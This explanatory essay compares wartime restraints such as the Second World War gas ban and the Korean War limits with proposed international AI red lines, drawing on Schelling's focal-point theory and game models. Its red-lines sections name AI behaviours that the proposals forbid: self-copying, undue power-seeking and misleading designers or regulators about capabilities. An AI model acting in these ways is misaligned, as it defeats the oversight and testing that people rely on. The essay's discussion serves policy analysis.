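# Why some wartime restraints hold, and what that implies for AI red lines

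## What is a wartime restraint, and what is an AI red line?

In the Second World War, both sides in Europe held large stocks of poison gas but did not use them against each other. Britain and Germany also avoided bombing each other's cities at first, but within a year each was bombing the other's. The same governments made both choices with the same things at stake, so hatred of the enemy or fear of defeat cannot by itself explain why one limit held and the other failed. In recent years, scientists, campaigners and some governments have asked for international limits on artificial intelligence, often called "red lines". The wartime cases are relevant to those proposals because they show how rivals treat a limit when keeping it might mean losing a war.

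A wartime restraint is a side's deliberate choice not to use a weapon, or not to attack a target or area, when it could. An army that has no gas shows no restraint by not using it, and an army that has gas but sees no advantage in using it shows very little. A limited war is one in which the sides hold back in this way or fight for less than the enemy's total defeat. In the Korean War, the standard example, the United States did not use its nuclear weapons, and its bombers mostly stayed south of the Yalu river, the border with China. Even the Second World War, which came about as close to total war as any, contained a limit.

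Governments reach such limits by explicit agreement or by tacit bargaining. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, the parties explicitly promised not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war. In tacit bargaining, the sides arrive at a shared limit through actions and expectations, without formal negotiation. The limit at the Yalu River in the Korean War was tacit. Each side could see what the other was not attacking and could guess what would happen if it stopped showing the same restraint. Tacit limits tend to settle on conspicuous places such as rivers and borders, which bargaining theorists call focal points.

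Most limits between enemies are conditional. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol with the reservation that they would stop honouring it towards any enemy who broke it first. Keeping a limit only as long as the other side keeps it is called reciprocity. A reprisal is a normally forbidden act done in answer to an enemy's violation. Its traditional purpose is to make the enemy stop, after which the limit is supposed to return. But the enemy may treat the reprisal as a new violation and answer it in turn. Whether the exchange stops there depends partly on whether it has a threshold to stop at, meaning a boundary between kinds of action. There is a threshold between "no gas" and "some gas", but not between "some gas" and "more gas", which differ only in amount.

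### Law, norm and fear of the reply

Laws, norms and fear of retaliation can each keep a weapon out of use, and writers on the subject often conflate them. A law is a written rule that binds the states that have accepted it. A norm is a shared sense that an act is wrong, and it can restrain even a government that has signed no treaty. Fear of retaliation restrains a government when it expects the enemy to do the same or worse to its own soldiers and cities.

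The easiest way to tell fear-based limits, norms and laws apart is by what would make each one fail. A limit that rests on fear of retaliation should fail when the enemy cannot retaliate, but a norm should still hold, because gassing a defenceless enemy is no less wrong than gassing a well-armed one, and arguably worse. A law can remain formally in force even when nobody obeys it.

Ratifying a legal ban on gas was neither enough to make a state hold back nor necessary for it. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol but used mustard gas in 1935 and 1936 in Ethiopia, which had no gas to retaliate with. The United States had not ratified the Protocol by the Second World War but used no gas in that war. The Italian case is also evidence against a norm strong enough to prevent gas use by itself. The American case is harder to interpret, because either a belief that gas was wrong or a fear of retaliation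 would have led the government to leave it in storage. Distinguishing between these motives requires evidence about what leaders said and planned in private.

In practice the three support each other. A treaty sets a line that everyone knows, which makes a breach easier to recognise and a threat of retaliation easier to believe.

### What people mean by an AI red line

In diplomacy, a red line is usually a warning from one government to another, with a stated or implied penalty. In AI policy, the phrase has come to mean a prohibition addressed to everyone. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, defines red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. In both senses, a red line is a stated limit that someone declares unacceptable to cross, with or without a penalty.

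A restraint is a limit that a state observes, while a red line is a limit that a person or government declares. Either can exist without the other. American pilots stopped at the Yalu although no treaty required it, and a government can declare a limit it has no intention of keeping. Nearly all the AI red lines under discussion are declarations that have not yet been tested in war.

AI red lines also differ from wartime restraints in who can cross them. People decide whether to fire gas shells, but some AI red lines concern what a system does, possibly when nobody asked it to. A post on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, bases its whole account on this distinction. A red line on use binds the people who deploy a system. For example, they may not use it for mass surveillance, even if it is capable of that. A red line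 on behaviour binds the designers, who must build the system so that it will not do the forbidden thing even on instruction. Punishment cannot remedy an irreversible loss of human control, so the post places the burden of proof on developers before release. It also concedes that developers probably cannot supply that proof for many systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

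### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The campaign began on 22 September 2025, when the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at a United Nations meeting in New York. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (a non-profit that works on AI governance) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counted more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. Ten of the individuals were Nobel laureates, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Signatories from the industry included the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. By 2026 the campaign counted more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations. All the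 heads of state and ministers in its totals are former ones, which suggests that the idea had little support among people with the power to act on it.

The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign wants any eventual treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, a way to audit compliance and an independent oversight body. But by the end of 2026 it hoped only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a ministerial statement from a group of willing states to begin them.

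The campaign did not say where the lines should go. It gives examples, such as a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI and a ban on systems that replicate themselves without human authorisation, but it endorses none of them and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. That helped to assemble a broad coalition. It also postponed the hard part, because people who agree that there should be a line may still disagree about every candidate for it. The campaign reports that the same six areas of risk came up at each of its workshops:

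- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The first four also appear in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). This overlap shows agreement on subjects, which is still far from agreement on thresholds.

### Is there an agreement in December 2026?

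There is none. Governments have instead issued a series of statements about testing, reporting and oversight.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes the broadest demands. The President of Finland published it on 21 September with signatures from leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification (any way for one side to tell whether another is complying) and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, though they named no thresholds. Stanciuc notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that neither the United States nor China signed. President Trump told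 the General Assembly on 22 September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

In Paris on 9 November, a smaller group of governments signed a declaration with AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to maintain a way of shutting down models within their control, including during training. The declaration contains no list of prohibited systems or actions. Its wording changed between published versions. In the version on the Canadian government's website, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Government of the Netherlands' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and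 security* (2026), is dated a day later and adds verification to that list. The first version lists six states and the second nine. By 23 November, President Macron was counting 18 heads of state and government, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

The United States and China have come closest to agreement on military decisions. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US government reported a wider understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work.

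The latest appeals show that international rules on AI still have to be negotiated. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His deadline is nearly a year after the campaign's. On 1 December, the Belarusian news site Charter 97, citing Politico, reported that EU ministers were calling for a global agreement on AI safety (*В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ*, 2026).

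Some narrower lines do exist. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses, including public social scoring, and is legally binding, but only within the EU's jurisdiction. In 2021, all 193 UNESCO members adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. It is better described as a declared norm, since governments can ignore it without legal penalty. Neither depends on how a rival would respond, whereas limits such as the Geneva Protocol's depended mainly on that once its parties had attached their reservations.

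### The scientists' red lines

A group of Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed specific red lines, which the campaign later declined to do. They met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about catastrophic risks from AI. Those present included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. According to the hosts' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the proposal on the second day to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

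The result, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has five lines, which the scientists described as a partial list:

- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people have expressly approved it and help to do it.
- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
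- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it is likely to cross the other lines, or capable of it.

The last of these protects the rest, since a system that could hide its abilities would make tests for the other four worthless. Some of the lines are sharper than others. Copying is an identifiable event, but "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are matters of degree, and a line that depends on them has the same weakness as a limit that allows some gas but not more. The post on the OECD site raises a similar problem with power-seeking, since it is unclear whether a system that gathers more computing power for a harmless task has crossed the line. It proposes marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrowing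 the grey area case by case.

For enforcement, the scientists proposed that governments register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and that countries open their markets only to those whose rules pass an international audit. In another joint statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Chinese and Western scientists proposed a different consequence for crossing a line, the immediate shutdown of the system and all its copies. A wartime reprisal differs from this penalty because it falls on an enemy who can retaliate, not on a machine.

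### Sorting the lines by what they forbid

The campaign sorts its examples into uses and behaviours. Asking what a state would have to give up is more useful for a comparison with war.

| What the line forbids | Proposed examples | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| A use of AI | Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons; mass surveillance; passing AI off as a human being | The same system, put to another purpose |
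| A kind of weapon | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control | Weapons under such control, and AI elsewhere in the armed forces |
| The development of a capability | Systems that can copy or improve themselves without approval; systems that nobody can shut down | Systems that developers can show to lack the capability |

"Meaningful human control", in the second row, is a disputed standard for how much a person must decide when a weapon attacks.

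Red lines on the same danger can fall into different rows depending on the verb they use. On cyberattacks, the campaign's example forbids the "uncontrolled release" of offensive AI agents, which would let a government build them and keep them for itself. Under the IDAIS line, no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks. Similarly, the campaign's example on weapons of mass destruction forbids deploying a system that helps to develop them, so a laboratory could still train one and keep it undeployed.

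The restraint on gas in the Second World War was a limit on use. Both sides kept making and storing gas, and these stockpiles allowed them to retaliate in kind. A red line against developing a capability is more demanding, because a state that observes it gives up the capability and, with it, the means to retaliate in kind.

Many of the proposed AI red lines have little to do with rivalry between armed states. A country that forbids chatbots to pose as people loses little if its neighbour allows it. Three groups of red lines do affect that rivalry: rules requiring humans to decide on nuclear use and other major strikes, limits on autonomous weapons, and limits on developing dangerous AI. A state that kept to these while a rival did not might lose a war, or fear that it would.

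## Why do rivals settle on some limits and not others?

Enemies who want to keep a war limited can rarely negotiate explicit limits. Offering to talk may look like weakness, neither side trusts the other to keep an agreement, and each may want the other to fear an unlimited war. Even so, enemies have sometimes settled on limits. The best-known explanation is in the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), whose third chapter treats limited war as a coordination problem. Both sides prefer some limit to none, but they disagree about which one and have to choose the same one without discussing it.

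### Choosing the same thing without talking

Schelling begins with people who want exactly the same thing. A couple lose each other in a department store, with no plan for meeting. Each tries to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too. They need a focal point, a place so obvious that each can be sure the other finds it obvious too.

Thomas Schelling tried coordination puzzles on what he called an "unscientific sample". When people had to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. When they had to meet a stranger somewhere in New York, with no time specified, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. The respondents lived in New Haven, which may explain why they chose the station, since what is obvious depends on who is choosing. It also depends on the alternatives. People who had to meet somewhere on a map went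 to the crossroads when there was only one among many houses, but most went to the house when the map had many crossroads and a single house.

Enemies, unlike the couple in the store, want different outcomes, so Schelling tested a game with unequal prizes. Players A and B each choose heads or tails without communicating. A match on heads pays $3 to A and $2 to B, a match on tails reverses those amounts, and a mismatch leaves both with nothing. Although heads favours A, 15 of the 22 people playing B chose it, as did 16 of the 22 playing A.

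A focal point can favour one side and still be worth accepting for the other. If B thinks A will choose heads with probability p, B can expect 2p dollars from heads and 3(1 − p) dollars from tails, so heads is the better choice whenever p is above 0.6. In the experiment p was 16/22, or about 0.73, so B could expect $1.45 from heads and 82 cents from tails. Agreeing on heads gives B a certain $2, whereas each player could expect $1.25 if both simply tossed a coin.

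But B gains only if nearly everyone follows the cue, and about three players in ten did not. If every A in the sample met every B, 58 per cent of the pairs would match. The As would average $1.66 and the Bs $1.25. The Bs would have got the same by tossing coins, so almost all the benefit of the focal point would go to the side it favoured.

In another game, two players each claimed a share of $100 and got nothing if the claims came to more than that. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. They may have chosen an equal split because it looks fair or because it is obvious, and this result alone cannot show which. In a variant that helps separate the two explanations, Schelling gave two players incomes of $100 and $150 and had them cover a joint tax bill of $25, again without talking. The problem has the same logic as dividing a sum of money, but most players now split the bill $10 to $15, in proportion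 to income. Mentioning incomes had made the proportional split the focal point. When he added details about family size and spending habits, that split stood out less, and most players went back to equal halves.

In the game closest to war, two commanders had the same map. Each had to order troops to a line and wanted to hold as much ground as possible without a fight. They would clash if their lines overlapped or left a gap, so they had to choose the same line. A river ran across the map, and 14 of 22 players on one side and 14 of 21 on the other drew their line exactly along it. (The footnote gives 23 for the second group, but its other figures fit only 21.) The remaining 15 players drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings across the two sides avoided a fight. A commander who thought the river gave the enemy too much had no better line to propose, because the map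 had several roads and no other line stood out.

### Limits of kind and limits of degree

Schelling concluded that in limited war, the terms of a tacit agreement must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. Poison gas is his main example. "Some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. Armies could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer to both sides than a complete ban. But each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and one wrong guess might have ended the chance of any limit. Both sides could understand "no gas" without explanation. This explains why the limit took the form of a complete ban in the Second World War, but the decision to observe it had other causes as well.

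The same reasoning explains why a side that gives up a focal point finds it hard to stop afterwards. A bargainer who has demanded 60 per cent can fall back to 50 and hold there. If he falls back to 49, the other side will expect further concessions and press for more. Troops who retreat to a river can expect the enemy to think they will make a stand there. Once they retreat beyond it, the enemy has no reason to think they will stop at one field rather than the next, even if their commander has firmly decided where to stop. They cannot correct the enemy's expectation without a landmark to point to. Similarly, a government that has fired gas shells on one front may sincerely intend to go no further, but its enemy cannot tell where it will stop.

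He also concludes that the parties must let the situation determine many of the terms. The only limit on which both can coordinate may favour one of them or be a nuisance to both. Negotiators could perhaps have found a better limit, but the parties can't adopt one that neither can communicate to the other.

A single proposal can be enough to settle which option both sides choose. In one of the games, two players had to pick the same letter out of five, and each letter paid them different amounts. One player proposed R, after which the organiser cut off all communication. R paid the other player only $2, while L would have paid $5. Eight of the nine people in that position still chose R, since it was the only proposal anyone had made. This is a reason to take declared red lines seriously even when the rival has not accepted them. A declaration can make one limit stand out when none did before,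 provided that the rival has heard it and nobody has declared a competing one.

### Do the experiments hold up?

Economists have since run many such games under stricter conditions and for real money. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a survey by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), shows that people coordinate well when they want the same thing, much as Schelling reported, but less well when their interests conflict.

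Even a small conflict of interest can make it much harder for people to coordinate on an obvious choice. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked pairs of players to match on one of two options, labelled X and Y. When every match paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed the payments so that matching on one option paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, while matching on the second option reversed the amounts. Only about half of the players now chose X, and the matching rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins. When the larger payment was $6 or $10 instead of $5.10, the rate was 46 or 47 per cent.

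Other experiments have given the theory more support. In one that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players sit at opposite sides of a board and claim discs of different value, and both get nothing if they claim the same disc. They can use distance as a cue, with each player taking the nearer disc. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three quarters of the players did so. When they were worth 10 and 1, 66 per cent did so on one side of the board and 52 per cent on the other. Distance still influenced players' choices, but less so as the inequality grew. Pairs deciding together followed focal points more often than individuals did, which is mildly encouraging, since governments decide in groups.

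Schelling also expected such cues to keep much of their influence when the parties can talk, but the evidence for that is weaker. When players had 90 seconds to exchange offers, they mainly tried first to claim all the money and then to divide it evenly. Distance influenced only who got the larger share when they could not divide all of it evenly.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to war. Most of the players had only one chance, whereas armies that misjudge each other can adjust later. Failure cost the players a few dollars, whereas a government that fears a general war has a far stronger reason to accept a limit it dislikes. But the conflict of interest in war is also far greater than the ten cents in the experiments. The experiments do at least count against assuming that clarity alone will make a limit hold. The limit also has to leave the disadvantaged side with a tolerable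 result.

### The limits of the Korean War

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South across the 38th parallel, the line of latitude that divided them. The United States and its allies fought for the South under the United Nations flag, and China later joined the North. Schelling used the war as his main example of a limited war and returned to it in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts from the book's discussion of it.

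The fighting was as fierce as in the world wars, but the war was limited because both sides held back from a few actions. The American limits, at the Yalu and on nuclear weapons, had counterparts on the other side. China and North Korea did not attack American bases in Japan or, except with shore batteries, American ships at sea. They also did not bomb South Korea, not even the vital port area of Pusan. Each side thus had a refuge that the other could have tried to attack. The United States supplied its forces from Japan and through Pusan, and China supplied its forces from Manchuria, the Chinese region north of the Yalu.

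All of these limits marked differences in kind. The Yalu was both a river and a national border. Japan lay across the sea and no fighting had reached it, so an attack there would have been an unmistakable new step. The line between nuclear and other weapons is harder to justify physically, because a large enough load of ordinary bombs can match a small nuclear explosion. Schelling answers, in the extracts on Isegoria, that everybody knows the difference and knows that everybody else knows it. He doubts that anyone would have respected a weight limit on ordinary bombs, whether one ton or ten.

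The limits were also conditional on Chinese restraint, and the American government was prepared to say so to its allies. According to a passage from the US Army's official history, reproduced on Korean War Online, the State Department wanted the French prime minister, René Pleven, who was due to visit in January 1951, to know that the United States would bomb bases in Manchuria if large-scale air attacks on UN troops came from them. It would also retaliate if the Chinese attacked American forces outside Korea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

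General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, wanted to drop most of these restrictions. He argued for a naval blockade of China, the bombing of Chinese military and industrial sites, the use of Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan and possibly nuclear weapons, according to *National Security Strategy*, lecture notes by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014). President Truman dismissed him in April 1951. The limits held in part because a civilian government overruled a commander who thought they were making him lose the war.

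#### A line that only one side saw

The 38th parallel held up much less well as a limit than the Yalu. In September 1950 UN forces routed the North Korean army and had to decide whether to stop at the old dividing line. China warned late that month that it would attack if American troops entered North Korea. The American government discounted the warning because, according to Slantchev, it ignored China and wrongly believed that Stalin controlled Mao. Ellis (2026) writes in *The United States and the Causes of War* that the chance to defeat the North and unify the country "proved too tempting to resist". UN troops reached the Yalu on 24 November. Two days later the Chinese attacked in force, and within three weeks they had crossed the parallel southward and announced that they would unify Korea themselves.

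The 38th parallel was a conspicuous line in Korea, but both sides sent their armies across it when they thought they could win. By March 1951 the front had settled near it again. The historian William Stueck, in an essay published by the National Archives, writes that during the preceding winter the war could at any moment have become a regional or even a global one. By early summer the leaders on both sides were willing to end it without a clear victory. Both sides respected the parallel only after each had tried to get past it and failed.

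This history supports a common complaint that theorists identify focal points only after the fact. Schelling named two natural stopping places in Korea, the parallel and the narrow "waist" of the peninsula further north. With the Yalu as a third, almost any outcome would have had a landmark nearby to explain it. Schelling conceded part of this, writing that his analysis does not show how likely a tacit agreement is, only "where to look for the terms". The complaint is easier to answer in a laboratory. Crawford and his co-authors first measured how many people chose X when their interests did not conflict, and only then used it in a game with conflict. Nobody can run that check on two governments. But the theory does make one prediction that history could refute. A long-lasting tacit limit on quantity, such as a cap on the size of bombs or the number of raids, with no conspicuous boundary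 to mark it, would be strong evidence against the theory.

The autumn of 1950 also shows that rivals can see different lines in the same situation. For China the important boundary was the 38th parallel, while for the Americans it was the Yalu. Schelling thought China intervened mainly out of military need, to prevent the conquest of all of Korea, and not because anyone had broken a rule. He may well be right about the motive, but China had announced a line beforehand, and the US government did not treat it as one.

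Experiments suggest that such mismatches are most likely where several options are prominent. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) asked students to try to choose the same name from a list of three. When the names were two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When they were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, students spread their choices almost evenly and matched no more often than they would have by chance. The difference was still easy to notice, since 92 per cent of another group picked Shanghai when asked which option others would think was different. So a difference in kind may not be enough for rivals to settle on the same limit, and a limit is safer when it is the only prominent one.

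Software that advises commanders, or acts for them, could add a further mismatch. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models coordination puzzles that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched or beat people, but they did worse where the obvious answer depended on culture, and people were clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Letting a model reason for longer did not help. One model produced elaborate justifications and then picked whatever came first in a list that the experimenters had shuffled. Telling the models to choose the most culturally relevant option closed the gap, but opposing armies could not count on each other's software having that instruction.

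### What keeps a limit in place once both sides have found it?

A focal point explains how two sides arrive at the same limit. It does not explain why either keeps to it on a day when breaking it would help. The standard tool for that question is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can keep a limit or break it. The usual payoffs are:

| | The other side keeps the limit | The other side breaks it |
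|---|---|---|
| You keep it | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You break it | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Each side gets T (5) if it alone breaks the limit, R (3) if both keep it, P (1) if both break it, and S (0) if it alone keeps it. If the game happens only once, breaking the limit is better whatever the other side does, since it yields 5 instead of 3 if the other side keeps the limit and 1 instead of 0 if the other side breaks it. Both sides therefore break it and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by keeping it.

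Repetition can change this. Suppose that the two sides meet round after round, and that each keeps the limit until the other breaks it and then never keeps it again. Let d, the discount factor, be the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with this one. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it is low for a government that is desperate or expects the war to end soon. Keeping the limit for good is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Breaking it brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as a breach when

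3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying through by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5. In general terms the condition is

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a side gains by breaking the limit first. The bottom is how much its position worsens once the other side retaliates. Competitive pressure raises the required d by raising T. If a breach brought 9 instead of 5, d would have to reach 0.75. Weak retaliation also raises the required d, because it leaves P higher. If the victim cannot retaliate at all, the breaker keeps getting T indefinitely and no value of d is high enough. Italy was roughly in that position when it used gas in Ethiopia.

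So far the reply has come in the next round, which assumes that the victim notices at once. Suppose instead that a breach goes unseen for k rounds. The breaker collects T in each of them and gets P only afterwards, and the same steps lead to

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Since d is less than 1, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller, so a longer delay requires a more patient government. With the original payoffs and k = 4, d has to be about 0.84, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

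| Rounds before the victim can answer | Lowest d if a breach brings 5 | Lowest d if a breach brings 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

If d is treated as the chance that the contest will go on for another round, a value of 0.5 means an expected contest of two rounds, and 0.84 means about six. Restraint depends on the prospect of future rounds, and some of those rounds pass before a hidden breach is discovered. Such concealment does happen in war, as when the Soviet Union secretly used its own pilots in Korea.

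The model uses conventional payoffs that nobody has measured for a real war, so it can show the direction of each factor's effect but can't predict particular cases. It also leaves out unintended breaches. It can't determine which limit two sides will adopt, because the same condition applies to good limits and silly ones. That choice depends on focal points, while the prospect of retaliation sustains the limit once the sides have adopted it.

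In practice, few governments answer one breach by abandoning a limit for good. According to the extracts on Isegoria, states tend to respond in kind. If the Soviet Union restricted the travel of American diplomats, the natural American response was to restrict Soviet diplomats, not to retaliate over fisheries. Responding in kind makes clear which limit the response is about. Schelling adds a motive for restraint that the two-by-two game leaves out. A side may accept a limited defeat rather than break the rules, because once they are broken, nobody can be sure of finding new ones in time to stop the war from spreading.

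#### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Kilgour and Zagare (2007) argue in *Explaining Limited Conflicts* that theorists in Schelling's tradition contradict themselves. These theorists usually assume that all-out war is the worst outcome for everyone, but then carrying out a threat of all-out war would be irrational, and a rational enemy would have no reason to believe it. Kilgour and Zagare's model allows a government to prefer fighting to giving in. In the model, a challenger decides whether to start a conflict, and a defender can concede, resist at the same level or escalate. If the defender resists or escalates, the challenger can escalate in turn.

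In one model of limited conflict, such conflict never happens when each side knows exactly what the other prefers, because either the challenger is deterred or the defender gives way at once. Limited conflict happens when the challenger is unsure whether the defender will resist. The challenger attacks expecting an easy win, meets a limited response, and goes no further because it now believes the defender would match any escalation. Korea in 1950, one of the examples given for the model, fits reasonably well, since Stalin approved the invasion only after assurances that the United States would stay out.

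Their result depends on treating a crisis as a single sequence of moves. In a long war, the prospect of future losses can sustain a limit even between sides that understand each other perfectly, as in the repeated game. But the criticism does correct Schelling on one point, which is that the reply that protects a limit has to be one the victim would want to carry out when the time came. A threat to answer gas with gas meets that condition more easily than a threat to answer it with a war that would destroy both sides.

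### Unequal rivals, and more than two

The theory grew out of the confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it may suit two evenly matched powers better than other rivals. When rivals are unequal, the stronger side may misjudge how the weaker will read its actions. After a reported North Vietnamese attack on American ships in the Tonkin Gulf in August 1964, President Johnson ordered a reprisal that he called "limited and fitting", and said he sought no wider war. American senators and Schelling both thought the reprisal well judged, and Schelling noted in the extracts on Isegoria that the enemy was the most important audience. However the North Vietnamese read it, the reprisal did not persuade them to stop, and a much wider war followed.

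Adding rivals makes it harder to settle on a limit. Schelling tried one game with three players, who had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order. The player whose letter came first got the largest prize. Most players chose alphabetical order (9 of 12, 10 of 12 and 14 of 16 in the three groups), but only 55 per cent of randomly formed trios would have agreed on it. If 90 per cent of players follow a cue, two players picked at random will both follow it 81 per cent of the time, but ten will all follow it only 35 per cent of the time.

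A limit is also harder to keep when more states are involved. If there are only two enemies, the victim of a breach knows who did it and has a strong reason to retaliate. With ten states, it may be unclear who broke the limit, and retaliation may hurt bystanders or frighten them into breaking it themselves. A state that can find other allies and trading partners has less to fear from any one rival's punishment. And each of the nine states that kept the limit may prefer to let another one retaliate.

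## Why did the great powers not use poison gas on each other in the Second World War?

The great powers held back mainly because each side expected the other to retaliate with gas, and thought the retaliation would do more harm than a first strike would do good. But the same governments bombed each other's cities even though they expected retaliation for that too, so fear can't be the whole explanation. A ban can't be the whole explanation either, because an earlier ban on gas had failed in April 1915, within nine months of the start of the First World War.

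### The ban that failed in 1915

The earlier ban dated from a peace conference at The Hague in 1899. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, governments agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion" of poisonous gases. The promise applied only in wars among the parties, and it lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined the fighting.

*Preparing for Poison Warfare* (Schmidt, 2017) explains that the declaration's wording did not cover irritants such as tear gas, gas released without a projectile, or shells that scattered metal fragments as well as gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened steel cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. A Cologne newspaper called this lawful and "extraordinarily mild". Even the British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told the king that it perhaps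 did not breach the declaration's literal terms. A separate Hague convention did forbid "poison or poisoned arms", which weakened the German case, but Germany had a case at all only because the drafters had banned a way of delivering gas instead of gas itself.

Britain responded with its own gas cylinders at Loos in September, where the wind changed and blew the gas onto hundreds of its own troops. In December Germany introduced phosgene, which is eighteen times as toxic as chlorine, and in July 1917 it introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs. After the first gas attack, the armies found no point at which to stop, and they fired an estimated 66 million gas shells during the war.

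### The Geneva Protocol

The *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), known as the Geneva Protocol, closed the gap that Germany had used. It covers gases and "all analogous liquids materials or devices", however an army delivers them. But it doesn't limit making or storing gas, and NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, points out that it has no verification mechanism. By the early 1930s, according to Schmidt, secret intelligence suggested that almost every signatory was developing gas for attack.

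The reservations narrowed the promise further. The usual one, quoted in The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), bound a state only toward other parties to the Protocol, and released it if an enemy or an enemy's ally broke the Protocol. So many governments attached this reservation that the Protocol became in effect a ban on first use. All the great powers except the United States and Japan ratified it before the war, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The American government objected to giving up tear gas in war when police forces used it at home. The United States ratified the Protocol only in 1975, and held that it did not cover riot-control agents.

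When war began in 1939, Britain, France and Germany all pledged to respect the Protocol, but none trusted the others to keep that pledge once it no longer suited them.

Scholars differ on why neither side used gas first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of past attempts to restrict weapons, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) emphasise the simplicity of the rule "no gas", as Schelling had before them, and fear of reprisal. They argue that this fear restrains armies in the heat of war when international disapproval does not. The historian Edward Spiers thinks a principal reason was that the armies were unprepared for gas, though Schmidt disagrees with him. In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro (1995) explains the restraint by what each military believed about how to fight. The political scientist Richard Price has made the best-known case for a moral taboo. He argues that gas is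 not plainly crueller than other weapons, but that treaties and public condemnation had set it apart as something civilised states did not use.

### Britain considers going first

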